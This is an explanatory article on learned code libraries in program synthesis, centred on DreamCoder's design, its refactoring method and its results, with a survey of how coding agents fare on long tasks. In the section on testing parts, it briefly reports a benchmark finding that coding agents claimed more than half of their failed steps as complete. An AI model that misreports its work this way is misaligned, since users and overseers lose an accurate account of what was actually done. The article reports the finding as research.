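# Learned libraries of abstractions for AI code generation: DreamCoder and its successors

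## Why long programs are hard to find, and what a library changes

Library learning is a technique in program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from examples of its behaviour or from a description. A system collects the code that its earlier solutions have in common, turns it into named functions, and uses them to write later programs. The best-known example is DreamCoder, which a group centred on MIT published in 2020 and 2021. Later systems combine the idea with large language models, and some keep libraries for coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run tests in a loop.

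Most AI programming doesn't use a learned library. Code completion continues what a programmer has begun to type. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes a scale by Dan Shapiro that runs from this "spicy autocomplete" to a "dark factory" that turns specifications into software nobody reads. Another common method is generate and test, in which the system writes many candidate programs, runs them against checks, and keeps one that passes. This works well when the checks are good and correct programs are not too rare among the candidates, but correct ones become rare when the program has to be long.

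A synthesis system starts from primitives, the functions and constants that its designers give it. These make up a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of problem. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that pairs a language model with a code compressor, formally defines the task as finding a program π such that π(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every given pair of input xᵢ and output yᵢ. A lookup table of the given answers would satisfy this but fail on any new input, so synthesis systems usually prefer short programs.

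An abstraction is a named, reusable piece of code with parameters, made from what several programs share. The library is the whole set of functions from which the system may build, primitives and abstractions together. If later functions call earlier learned ones, the library is hierarchical. This Python fragment, for lists without repeated numbers, has three layers:

```python
def largest(xs):
    return [x for x in xs if all(x >= y for y in xs)][0]

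def nth_largest(xs, n):
    if n == 1:
        return largest(xs)
    return nth_largest([x for x in xs if x < largest(xs)], n - 1)

def sort_down(xs):
    return [nth_largest(xs, n) for n in range(1, len(xs) + 1)]
```

Once `nth_largest` exists, sorting takes one line. DreamCoder learned to sort lists in much this way. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) report in *DreamCoder* that the system found a solution with five function calls in under ten minutes of search. The same program written in primitives has 32 calls, and they estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

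### The case for libraries in five premises

Ellis and colleagues conclude from examples like this one that "only with acquired domain-specific expertise do most problems become practically solvable." *Discovering Abstractions from Language via Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Grand's 2023 MIT thesis, applies the argument to language models. Grand writes that they often need "thousands of guesses" for a hard task, whereas human programmers build up "hierarchical libraries of abstractions". The LILO paper adds a reason specific to language models, which produce text in small units called tokens: with a library, a model "can deploy entire blocks of code with just a few tokens".

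The argument needs five premises:

1. The cost of finding a program rises steeply with its length.
2. A library shortens programs.
3. Real software repeats structure.
4. A machine can find that structure in finished programs.
5. The program writer then uses what the machine found.

A compressor may extract an elegant function that no later program calls, or a system may improve for reasons unrelated to its library. To tell these cases apart, it helps to distinguish use from reuse. A system uses a function if one solution calls it, and reuses it only if solutions to further problems call it too. A fair test of the library also requires a compute-matched comparison, in which the system and its baseline get the same amount of computation. Otherwise, gains from extra attempts could be mistaken for a benefit of abstraction.

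### What shorter programs do to the search

Suppose a system has 10 functions and needs a program of 12 calls. If any function can go in any position, there are 10¹² candidates. Arguments and types in real languages change this count, but it still grows exponentially with program length. If the system learns four more functions, each call has 14 options instead of 10, so whether the new functions help the search depends on how much they shorten the program.

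| Functions in the library | Calls in the program | Candidates of that length |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 primitives | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 14, with large savings | 4 | 38,416 |
| 14, with small savings | 10 | about 290 billion |
| 14, with one call saved | 11 | about 4 trillion |
| 14, new functions unused | 12 | about 57 trillion |

If the new functions shorten the solution to four calls, the search is about 26 million times smaller than before learning. If the solution uses none of them, the search is about 57 times larger. In this example, the library makes the search smaller only if the solution takes 10 calls or fewer, so saving a single call is not enough.

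Ellis and colleagues write in a footnote that search difficulty is roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions with high probability at each decision. A library reduces depth "at the expense of breadth". DreamCoder counters the increase in breadth with its recognition model, a neural network that predicts which functions the solution to a given problem needs.

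A good predictor can greatly shorten the search without a library. Systems of this kind give each function a weight, and a program's probability is the product of the weights of its functions. A system that tries programs from most to least probable reaches one of probability q after at most 1/q candidates, because the probabilities sum to at most one. With 10 equally likely functions, a 12-call program has probability 10⁻¹². If a neural network puts half its weight on the right function at each of the 12 choices, the probability rises to 1 in 4,096, so the search needs at most 4,096 candidates, compared with 38,416 for the library without guidance. Guidance and library together would need at most 2⁴ = 16, if the guidance stayed as good. So when a system with both parts finds programs faster, the speed alone is not evidence that the library helps. To test that, an experiment has to remove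 one part and keep the other.

### The utility problem

Planning researchers ran into the problem of unused functions decades before DreamCoder. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A macro-operator, or macro, combines several actions into one that the planner can apply in a single step, much as an abstraction combines several calls into one. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023) traces macros back to the 1970s and 1980s. Planners often got slower as they stored more macros, although researchers had hoped they would get faster.

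*On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) explains that a macro usually inherits the arguments of the actions inside it, so there are more ways to fill it in. With ten objects in the world, an action with two arguments has 100 possible instances and a macro with three has 1,000, before inapplicable ones are ruled out. Each instance is another branch the planner has to consider. A macro therefore has to reduce the search by more than its extra branches add to it, a requirement planning researchers call the utility problem.

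One response was to learn less. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, described MORRIS, a problem solver that keeps a fragment of a plan only if the fragment recurs frequently or helps with a difficult subproblem. Minton's later system Prodigy put a number on each learned rule for guiding the search. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give the formula:

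utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking whether it applies

A rule that saves ten seconds but applies one time in twenty saves an average of half a second per check. If each check takes 0.6 seconds, the planner is faster without the rule. Chaudhry and Holder describe a typical curve in which planning time falls as learned knowledge accumulates, reaches a minimum, and then climbs. In the domains they studied, the minimum came after fewer than five training examples. They used a small set of problems and an old kind of system, so that number does not carry over to modern libraries, but the curve's shape is what we would expect from the search arithmetic.

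Another response was to store macros but consider only a few at a time. *Macro-FF* (2011) describes a planner that first solves an easier version of the problem, in which no action undoes anything. It then considers a macro only if all of the macro's actions occur in that plan. DreamCoder's recognition model serves a similar purpose, but it is a neural network rather than a hand-made filter. Grand and colleagues warn that in hand-designed languages, too, "inclusion of extraneous primitives can make search intractable".

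### When a shared function pays for itself

To keep a library small and useful, systems usually choose its functions by compression. This means minimising description length, which is the size of the library plus the size of all programs written with it. Grand and colleagues choose one new function f by minimising |f| + Σ|π′|, where |f| is the size of its definition and π′ stands for each finished program after the system has rewritten it to use f.

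The programs (+ (* 3 3) 1), (+ (* 5 5) 1) and (+ (* 7 7) 1) are written with the operator first, so the first one means 3 × 3 + 1. Each has 5 symbols, ignoring brackets, for a total of 15. If a library defines f(x) = (+ (* x x) 1), the programs become (f 3), (f 5) and (f 7), with 2 symbols each. Including the 5 symbols in the body of f, the total falls to 11. With only two programs, it falls from 10 to 9, and with one it rises from 5 to 7. Defining f reduces the total for n such programs by 3n − 5 symbols.

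If we also count two symbols for the name f and the parameter x, the function no longer saves symbols when only two programs use it. Under either count, a function with only one caller increases the total, so choosing library functions by compression requires them to be reused.

Compression can also produce layers, in which one library function calls another. Squaring looks like the more general idea in these programs, but adding only s(x) = (* x x) gives a total of 15 symbols, 3 for the definition and 4 for each program. Keeping both functions, with f defined as (+ (s x) 1), gives 13. The compressor chooses f alone, which gives 11. Suppose three more programs arrive, each of which squares a number in some other setting. Each is one symbol shorter with s, so the two-layer library now has the smallest total, by one symbol. Whether a hierarchy is worth having therefore depends on the mix of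 problems, which a system cannot determine from its first three solutions alone.

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) examines this gap between past and future problems by studying how people make helper functions while building geometric patterns. It distinguishes retrospective compression, which selects the helpers that best shorten the solutions so far, from prospective compression, which selects those that will best shorten the whole series, including solutions not yet written. The study hypothesises that people do something closer to prospective compression, and compares their choices with those of models that compress retrospectively or merely favour regular patterns. A machine library's compression score on solved problems is evidence about those problems, so its reuse on new ones needs to be measured separately.

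### Repetition, discovery and use

Some software clearly repeats itself enough for a library to help, and its shared code comes in layers. In BoringSSL, a widely used cryptography library, the code for one encryption mode (AES-GCM) builds on the code for the basic AES cipher, and a related mode shares another component with AES-GCM. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses that structure to set coding agents a series of tasks in which later functions call earlier ones. Human engineers designed those layers, however, so the example supports the premise that software has shared structure but doesn't show how much remains for a machine to find once programmers have written the obvious libraries themselves.

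*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021), the conference paper on the system, calls for problems from a consistent domain that range from easy to hard, with the same abstractions useful throughout. Easy problems about lists followed by hard ones about graphs would not work, because what the system learned on the lists would not help with the graphs. Ordinary software projects are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

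Programs may share structure that doesn't show in their text. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Written in primitives, each is a complicated recursive function, and the common idea (apply some operation to each element) appears only after refactoring, which means rewriting code into a different form that behaves the same. A compressor must therefore search over rewritings as well as candidate functions. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* includes a proof that finding the single best helper is NP-complete even for a restricted class of flat programs. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, so working systems use approximations or searches that happen to be fast on the programs they are given.

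The last premise, that the program writer uses what the machine found, failed badly in one of LILO's own experiments. Grand and colleagues gave a language model a library of compressed functions with labels such as fn_42, and its average success on string-editing tasks fell from 76% to 53%. The functions were sound, but the model struggled to work out where to use them. Function names make no difference to an enumerating search, but a language model relies mostly on names and context, so for it the library is also documentation.

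### Testing parts without reusing them

Large programs can become easier to build even without a library. A writer that gets each step right 99% of the time is far better than random search. If errors are independent and any error is fatal, its probability of writing a correct 500-step program is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If only the finished program is tested, the writer needs about 152 attempts on average, or about 76,000 steps.

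If we divide the same program into five parts of 100 steps and test each part separately, each attempt at a part succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a part takes 2.7 attempts on average. All five parts take about 14 attempts, or some 1,400 steps. This is less than a fiftieth of the work needed when the program is tested only as a whole, even though no part is reused.

If two of the five parts in the example are the same function, the writer has only four parts to produce and needs about 11 part-attempts instead of 14. This saving of a fifth is worthwhile but small compared with what the tests saved. Reuse would matter more if one part had fifty callers. When a system both tests the functions it writes and stores them for reuse, an improvement in its results could come from either. A suitable control would write and test the same parts but discard them after each problem.

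The calculation assumes that the tests catch every mistake and that correct parts fit together. Both assumptions are optimistic for coding agents. Zeng and colleagues found that agents reported 52% of the steps they failed as complete, with no known shortcoming. The agents tended to stop once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent's own tests repeat its misreadings of the specification. Successful runs more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program. A missed mistake does more harm in a library, because every later caller inherits it.

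### How agents' success falls with task length

Current agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, summarises this with a 50% time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs and fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rate against that length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This horizon has grown quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) compared eight later frontier models with the earlier trend and found all of them above it, by a median factor of 3.6. If the more recent trend, based on models released up to April, holds, the 50% horizon would reach a human work-week around December 2026. However, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

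Current agents still have difficulty with very long programming tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) reported that frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of 20 such tasks, on which attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens. The November study by Zeng and colleagues is more relevant to libraries because its agents must keep building on their own code. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps, and each step is a request that would take hours of work, such as moving an interpreter to the next version of its language. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of nine models, passed 56.8% of steps but completed only 18.5% of whole tasks. Across all nine models, the share of runs that had not yet failed fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last fifth.

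These figures do not fit the 0.99⁵⁰⁰ calculation, which assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If every step had an independent 56.8% chance, a task of eight steps, the median length, would succeed about 1% of the time, and the real figure is many times higher. Successes and failures tend to cluster, with agents passing 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of that difference must come from pooling easy tasks with hard ones and strong models with weak ones. METR's data show a similar pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks that had mixed results but do little for those the agent always fails.

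*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons why agents fail more often on longer tasks: ordinary errors may compound, longer tasks may contain harder steps, or the agent's earlier work may make its later work harder. In its example, an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, so compounding alone predicts that it will complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides compounding is lowering its success rate, and identifying the cause requires an experiment that changes one factor.

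The ChainSWE benchmark contains 304 software bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each began from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures in the chained setting, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from the correct version. Agents also scored lower in continuous work on SWE-Milestone, reaching at best 38%, compared with about 80% on separate milestones. Peng and colleagues caution that these two numbers are not directly comparable until someone combines the separate scores into a prediction for the whole.

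The length of an agent's run, as opposed to the length of the task, is a poor guide to whether the agent will fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the link between long runs and failure reverses depending on whether one controls for the agent or for the difficulty of the task.

These results show that long programs remain hard even for very capable agents, which leaves a problem that a library might solve. But in ChainSWE, the agents did worse because they were building on their own code, as a system with a learned library does all the time. For a library to help, its code has to be better than what the agent writes on average, and none of these benchmarks tests whether it would be.

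### Systems before DreamCoder

The idea that a program-writing system should make its own subroutines is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s John Koza added automatically defined functions to genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by mutation and recombination. Each program's subroutines evolved along with it, so code was reused mainly within the solution to one problem. Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein extended reuse across problems in *Learning Programs: A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach* (2010), with a statistical model in which a piece of code becomes more probable for one task once other tasks have used it. In *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery* (2013), Eyal Dechter and colleagues introduced a cycle of searching for programs, compressing the solutions into new primitives, and searching again with those primitives. EC², which Kevin Ellis and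 colleagues presented in 2018, added a neural network to guide the search. Ellis and colleagues say that DreamCoder largely follows EC²'s architecture. DreamCoder's main novelty is automatic refactoring, which lets it find common functions in programs that look quite different.

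## DreamCoder: how it learns a library

DreamCoder starts with a small programming language and a set of unsolved problems. Each problem is a handful of examples, such as a few lists of numbers paired with the lists the program should return, or a single picture for the program to draw. Ellis and colleagues typically gave the system 100 to 200 training problems from one domain, without solutions. Training produces a library of functions and a recognition model, which together speed up the search for solutions to new problems of the same kind.

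For list problems, the starting language had 20 primitives. They included some arithmetic operations, a test for prime numbers, `map`, which applies an operation to every element of a list, and `fold`, which combines the elements one at a time into a single result. Every primitive has a type, so the search never generates a program that adds a number to a list.

The starting language should be low-level because DreamCoder is meant to replace the expert who would otherwise design a specialised one by hand. It must also be able to express a solution to every training problem, because learned functions only combine primitives, which shortens programs but doesn't expand what the language can express. In practice, choosing primitives is a compromise. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, adapted DreamCoder to ARC, a set of visual puzzles about coloured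 grids. They found that overly specialised primitives can leave puzzles unsolvable, while overly elementary ones can make solutions too long to find. Because the puzzles were hard, they supplied many ready-made operations instead of relying on DreamCoder to discover them.

The problems need to range from easy to hard because DreamCoder builds its library from the solutions it finds. As a baseline, Ellis and colleagues ran a plain enumeration of programs for 24 hours per problem, trying up to 400 million candidates. With ten equally likely functions, that covers every program of up to eight calls. If every problem needed twelve calls, a search of this size would probably solve none of them, and the system would have no code to learn from. A few problems with short solutions are enough for learning to start, but they must come from the same domain as the harder ones because the functions learned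 from them have to be useful there too.

DreamCoder tries a random selection of problems in each cycle, solves those it can, and can retry the rest later, so nobody has to sort the problems by difficulty.

In *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, the 2018 paper on DreamCoder's predecessor EC², Ellis, Morales and colleagues wrote that they wanted to capture how people learn to solve problems quickly in a new domain, not to automate software engineering or synthesise large bodies of code. They chose problems that have short solutions once a good language is available.

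### Waking: the search for programs

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases: waking, abstraction sleep and dreaming. The names come from the wake-sleep algorithm that Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and colleagues published in 1995. Their algorithm alternates between using a neural network to interpret real data and training that network on data sampled from the system's own model. DreamCoder adds a second sleep phase, abstraction sleep, in which the library grows.

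Three equations describe the cycle. In them, x is a problem, ρ is a program and L is the library. P[x|ρ] measures how well the program solves the problem. For problems given as inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise. P[ρ|L] is the program's probability under the library, which is high for programs that use few functions and common ones. The equation for waking is:

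ρₓ = argmax over ρ of P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L], for each problem x

"Argmax over ρ" means the program ρ that makes the expression largest. Among the programs that solve the problem, DreamCoder looks for the one that is most probable under the current library. This in effect favors short programs.

To turn [7 2 3] into [4 3 8] and [3 8] into [9 4], a program has to reverse the list and add one to each number. If the library already has a function f₁ that adds one and a function f₂ that helps to reverse a list, (map f₁ (fold f₂ nil x)) is a solution, where `nil` is the empty list. DreamCoder finds it by generating complete programs and running each one on these two examples.

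DreamCoder tries programs in order of the probability that the recognition model gives them for this problem, most probable first, and stops when time runs out. It then ranks the solutions by their probability under the library and keeps the best five. A poor prediction from the recognition model therefore slows the search or makes it miss a solution, but cannot make a failing program count as correct. A program that fits the examples by accident still counts. The list problems had 15 examples each, which makes such accidents less likely but doesn't rule them out.

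Keeping five solutions to a problem gives the next phase more options, since the shortest one doesn't always have the most in common with solutions to other problems.

DreamCoder also saves a lot of computation by working on a random batch of problems in each cycle, whereas EC² attempted all of them every time. On list and text problems, DreamCoder ran for ten cycles, each limited to 12 minutes on 64 processors. EC² had needed three cycles, each limited to 120 minutes on 128 processors, which is six times the search time. Because the saving comes from the batches rather than the library, Ellis and colleagues gave EC² the same batches before comparing the two systems.

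### Abstraction sleep: what counts as a good library

During abstraction sleep, the solved programs stay fixed and the library changes. Ellis and colleagues write the update as:

L = argmax over L of P[L] × ∏ₓ (max over refactorings ρ of ρₓ of P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L])

The symbol ∏ₓ multiplies together the terms for all problems. P[L] is higher for libraries that contain less code. DreamCoder therefore looks for a small library that makes the solutions as probable as possible when each is rewritten in the way that best suits the library.

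Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a description length, as the product becomes a sum and the largest probability becomes the smallest length:

description length = −log P[L] + Σₓ (min over refactorings ρ of ρₓ of −log(P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L]))

The first term is the length of the library and the second is the total length of the programs. All stored solutions to input-output problems have P[x|ρ] = 1, so only their probability under the library matters.

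Measuring a program's length in bits differs a little from counting its symbols. With logarithms to base 2, a function with probability 1/2 adds one bit to the length each time the program calls it, and a function with probability 1/64 adds six. Replacing three rare calls with one new function therefore shortens the program more than replacing three common ones. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* that this measure tailors the library to DreamCoder's search, because a program's length in bits is closely related to how long the search takes to find it.

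The 2021 version of the objective also counts all five stored solutions to a problem rather than only the best one, and it adds a fixed penalty for each library function's weight, on top of the penalty for the length of its code. DreamCoder repeatedly adds the function that most improves the score, and stops when no addition helps. According to Bowers and colleagues, it also discards functions that are useful in the solutions to only one problem, so any function it keeps is reused, at least across the training problems.

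### Why DreamCoder compares rewritten programs

EC² looked for new functions in the code as written. For example, a program that replaces full stops with hyphens and one that replaces hyphens with commas differ only in those characters. EC² could extract the shared code, turn the characters into parameters, and get a general function for replacing one character with another.

This fails if programs share an idea but not a piece of text that works on its own, as with the two programs mentioned earlier that double every number in a list and subtract one from every number. Ellis and colleagues use this pair to show how refactoring helps. Both programs are recursive, which means that they call themselves on the rest of the list. In Python they would look like this, where `l[0]` is the first element and `l[1:]` is everything after it:

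```python
def double_all(l):
    return [] if l == [] else [l[0] + l[0]] + double_all(l[1:])

def subtract_one(l):
    return [] if l == [] else [l[0] - 1] + subtract_one(l[1:])
```

Simply replacing `l[0] + l[0]` and `l[0] - 1` with a parameter doesn't work, because `l` is a different list at each recursive call and the caller can't supply its value in advance.

The solution is to rewrite `l[0] + l[0]` as a small function applied to `l[0]`, namely `(lambda z: z + z)(l[0])`. In the same way, `l[0] - 1` becomes `(lambda z: z - 1)(l[0])`. The programs still do the same thing, but the part that differs is now a self-contained function, and the caller can pass it in. What remains is `map`:

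```python
def map(f, l):
    return [] if l == [] else [f(l[0])] + map(f, l[1:])
```

The original programs shrink to `map(lambda z: z + z, l)` and `map(lambda z: z - 1, l)`. This example comes from a separate experiment whose starting language had recursion but not `map`.

DreamCoder has to rewrite its solutions with a candidate function before it can measure the function's benefit. It found those solutions before the function existed, so none of them calls it. If DreamCoder scored the new library on the original programs, the function would lengthen the library without shortening any program.

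### Running function calls backwards

DreamCoder writes programs in a form of the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions. In this notation, (λ (x) (+ x x)) is the function that takes x and returns x + x. Applying it to 5 is written ((λ (x) (+ x x)) 5), and substituting 5 for x gives (+ 5 5). This substitution, called beta-reduction, is what happens when a program calls a function.

Inverse beta-reduction goes the other way. It starts from (+ 5 5) and finds the function calls that would have produced it. Suppose we pull out the number 5 as an argument. Each of the two 5s in the sum can either become x or stay as it is, so there are four possibilities:

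```text
((λ (x) (+ x x)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ x 5)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ 5 x)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ 5 5)) 5)
```

All four evaluate to 10, but they contain different functions: one doubles its input, two add five to it, and one ignores it. We could also pull out the plus sign, which gives ((λ (f) (f 5 5)) +), where the function applies any operation to two fives. Most of these rewritings are useless. A function is worth having only if other programs also contain it, so DreamCoder can't identify the useful ones from a single program.

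A list of all rewritings would quickly become too long. In a program with twenty 5s, pulling out the number 5 alone gives 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. A version space avoids the list by storing the choices instead. The four rewritings above become one expression:

```text
((λ (x) (+ {5 or x} {5 or x})) 5)
```

For the program with twenty 5s, a single expression with twenty such choices represents all million rewritings. Version spaces are older than DreamCoder. FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that learns text edits from examples, uses a similar structure.

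DreamCoder builds these expressions from the smallest parts up. It can replace a single 5 with x, which requires the argument to be 5, or leave it alone, which allows any argument. For a sum, DreamCoder combines the options for the left side with those for the right and keeps only the arguments that work for both. This means x can replace both numbers in (+ 5 5), since both require the argument 5, but not in (+ 5 6), where the argument would have to be 5 and 6 at once. DreamCoder performs all these steps on whole sets of programs without listing each program.

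### Combining rewritings of different parts

One step of inverse beta-reduction introduces one function call, but a program may need several. In (* (+ 1 1) (+ 5 5)), both sums double a number. If `double` stands for (λ (x) (+ x x)), one step can produce (* (double 1) (+ 5 5)) or (* (+ 1 1) (double 5)). Producing (* (double 1) (double 5)) takes two steps, and rewriting a program with ten such sums would take ten.

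This would be a serious problem because the computation the method needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. DreamCoder solves it with an idea from equivalence graphs, or E-graphs, which record that different expressions have the same meaning. Once one step has shown that (+ 1 1) equals (double 1) and that (+ 5 5) equals (double 5), the graph allows both replacements at once. In effect, DreamCoder rewrites each part of the program separately and then allows any combination of the results.

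Ellis and colleagues set the limit to three steps in most experiments. The parts of a program are rewritten independently and the limit applies to each part, so the final version may contain many more than three new calls. The `map` example needs one step to turn `l[0] + l[0]` into a function applied to `l[0]`, and a second to move that function out so that the caller can pass it in.

Each of the two recursive programs in that example has about 10¹⁴ refactorings within the limit. DreamCoder represents them in a graph of about 10⁶ nodes, which it computes in minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that listing and searching the refactorings one by one would take centuries. For a fixed number of steps, the graph's size grows polynomially with the length of the program.

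DreamCoder takes its candidate functions from pieces of these refactorings. To evaluate a candidate, it extracts the shortest version of each program from the graph, counting a library function's name as one symbol. With `double` in the library, the shortest version of `(* (+ 1 1) (+ 5 5))` is `(* (double 1) (double 5))`, which has five symbols instead of seven, not counting brackets. Checking every candidate against every program proved too slow, so DreamCoder uses an approximate search that keeps up to a million of the most promising candidates for each version space. It may therefore miss the best function even when the graph contains it.

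The method also misses similarities that don't involve function calls. For example, 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, but DreamCoder would have to swap the factors in one of them to detect this, and inverse beta-reduction cannot do that. Another reason the approach is hard to scale, according to Bowers and colleagues, is that a function with several parameters may need a long chain of rewriting steps before it appears, and each step multiplies the computation required. Their own compressor, Stitch, finds shared code much faster because it mostly skips the rewriting. When they tried a version of the `map` example written with `fold` instead of explicit recursion, one round of rewriting was enough for a matching method like Stitch's to find the shared code.

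### Dreaming: training the recognition model

The third update trains the recognition model. Ellis and colleagues write it as:

Train Q(ρ|x) ≈ P[ρ|x, L], with x drawn from the training problems ("replay") or from the library ("fantasy")

Q(ρ|x) is the probability the network assigns to program ρ given problem x, and P[ρ|x, L] is the probability the program should have given the problem and the library L. The network learns to predict which programs solve a problem, so that the next waking phase can try those first.

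Half of the training data are replays, which are problems DreamCoder has already solved, paired with their solutions. Replays keep the training focused on real problems, but there are at most a couple of hundred of them, far too few to train a large neural network. The other half are fantasies, which DreamCoder creates by running programs made from library functions on inputs from the training problems. Each program's inputs and outputs form a new problem, with the program as its solution, and DreamCoder can generate an unlimited number of these.

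Several programs may produce the same outputs for a fantasy, and DreamCoder trains the network on the most probable one, even if a different program generated the fantasy. To find the most probable program, the system goes through programs from most to least probable and records the outputs of each. If x and x + 0 both solve a fantasy, the network learns to answer x.

Fantasies help only if they resemble real problems. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee first trained their version on ARC puzzles, the network did well on invented puzzles but its predictions were useless on real ones. The random programs were so complicated that even a person could not have solved the puzzles they produced. Limiting the programs to a depth of three primitives largely fixed this. With the trained network, the search tried about a tenth as many programs before finding a solution.

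### How the network rules out equivalent programs

A search wastes much of its time on different programs that do the same thing. For example, adding zero to an expression doesn't change its result. Similarly, a sum of five numbers can be bracketed in 14 ways, and a sum of ten in 4,862 ways, without changing the total. Designers of specialised languages often forbid such duplicates by hand. DreamCoder has to learn which combinations to avoid, and relearn this whenever its library grows.

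The network in EC² predicted a single probability for each function, regardless of where the function appeared in the program. This unigram model can't stop the search from adding zero without also making zero unlikely everywhere else, including in programs that need it.

DreamCoder uses a bigram model, which predicts what is likely to appear as each argument of each function. The number 0 can then be unlikely as an argument of addition but common elsewhere. The number 1 can be unlikely as the second argument of division, where it changes nothing, but likely as the first, where it gives a reciprocal. If addition is unlikely as the first argument of another addition, only one way of bracketing a sum remains probable.

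The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities predicted for its parts. For (+ 9 (* a a)), there are five parts: addition at the top, 9 as its first argument, multiplication as its second argument, and a variable as each argument of the multiplication. For a library of 30 functions with up to three arguments each, the table of predictions has about 3,000 entries. The network computes the table once per problem, and the search then only has to look up numbers in it. A model that considered the whole unfinished program could rule out more duplicates, but it would have to run at every step, which would be too slow for a search that tests so many candidates.

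Ellis and colleagues tested the two parts of this design, the bigrams and the training on a single best solution, in a small language for adding zeros and ones. As the alternative to a single best solution, they trained the network to spread its probability over all the programs that could have produced the outputs. They then drew 500 programs from each trained network:

| Training target | Type of prediction | Brackets grouped to the right | Adds zero |
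|---|---|---:|---:|
| All matching programs | Unigram | 63.0% | 37.4% |
| All matching programs | Bigram | 55.8% | 31.9% |
| Single best program | Unigram | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| Single best program | Bigram | 97.9% | 2.5% |

Only the combination of bigrams and a single target worked. The unigram network with a single target added zero even less often, but only because it had stopped using zero. The table shows one training run. In other runs the network settled on grouping to the left, which is equally good because the network only needs to settle on one form. Ellis and colleagues also prove that a network with the best possible score on this training objective will break such symmetries, although ordinary training may not reach that score.

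Some duplicates remain, such as a + b and b + a. The search needs only one of them, but to choose consistently it would have to compare the two arguments. A bigram model relates a function to only one of its arguments at a time, so it can't make this comparison in general.

### How the library and the network improve each other

A larger library gives the network better training data. Early in training, random programs are simple and mostly unstructured. In the drawing domain, for example, most draw a few line segments. Later, they combine learned functions to draw structured pictures that never appeared among the training problems, and these pictures are more like the problems the network will have to solve.

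The network helps improve the library by finding more solutions. Ellis and colleagues give the example of text problems whose output is always shorter than the input, which suggests that the program removes characters. A network that has learned this can try the relevant functions early and solve problems that the search would otherwise not finish in time. Abstraction sleep then searches these new solutions and may find a function that the earlier solutions did not contain.

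The process can also stall if a cycle produces no new solutions, because the compressor then receives the same programs as before and the next fantasies are generated from much the same library. Progress then depends on whether a better-trained network or another random batch helps the system solve one more problem.

Because the network and the library depend on each other, it is harder to measure how much each contributes. Removing the network deprives the search of guidance, but it also changes the library, which then grows from fewer solutions. Without library learning, the network has to train on programs made only from the original primitives. To isolate the value of guidance, an experiment would have to search with the same finished library twice, with and without the network. To isolate the value of the library, it would have to compare two libraries, each with a network trained for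 it, using the same amount of computation for both.

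## DreamCoder: what it learned and how well it solved problems

Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 109 list problems, including sorting. The starting language had no function for sorting or filtering a list. DreamCoder built up to sorting over six cycles. It first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements of a list that pass a test, and used it to define a function for the largest element. It then learned a function for the nth largest element and wrote the sorting program, as in the earlier Python example.

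The estimate of 10⁷² years is based on a 32-call program, which is this five-call solution with every learned function expanded into primitives. At the speed of Ellis and colleagues' enumeration baseline, a search lasting 10⁷² years would cover about 10⁸³ programs.

The estimate overstates the library's benefit. The program written out in this way includes any repeated code, so there may be a shorter way to sort with the primitives. The estimate also leaves out the help the network could give without a library.

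### Libraries for drawing, building and editing text

DreamCoder learned a separate library for each domain. Its library for lists had about 20 functions. In LOGO, a language in which programs steer a pen across a canvas, it learned to draw polygons, circles and spirals of any size. It also learned a function for radial symmetry, which takes a whole drawing program as input and repeats it around a centre. Some functions were harder to interpret, such as one that draws an S-shaped curve, but DreamCoder used them in many drawings.

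To build towers of toy blocks, the programs control a simulated hand. DreamCoder learned library functions for arches, staircases, bridges, and walls with adjustable width and height. These match the kinds of objects in the training problems, which is good evidence that the compressor can find shared structure when a problem set contains plenty of it.

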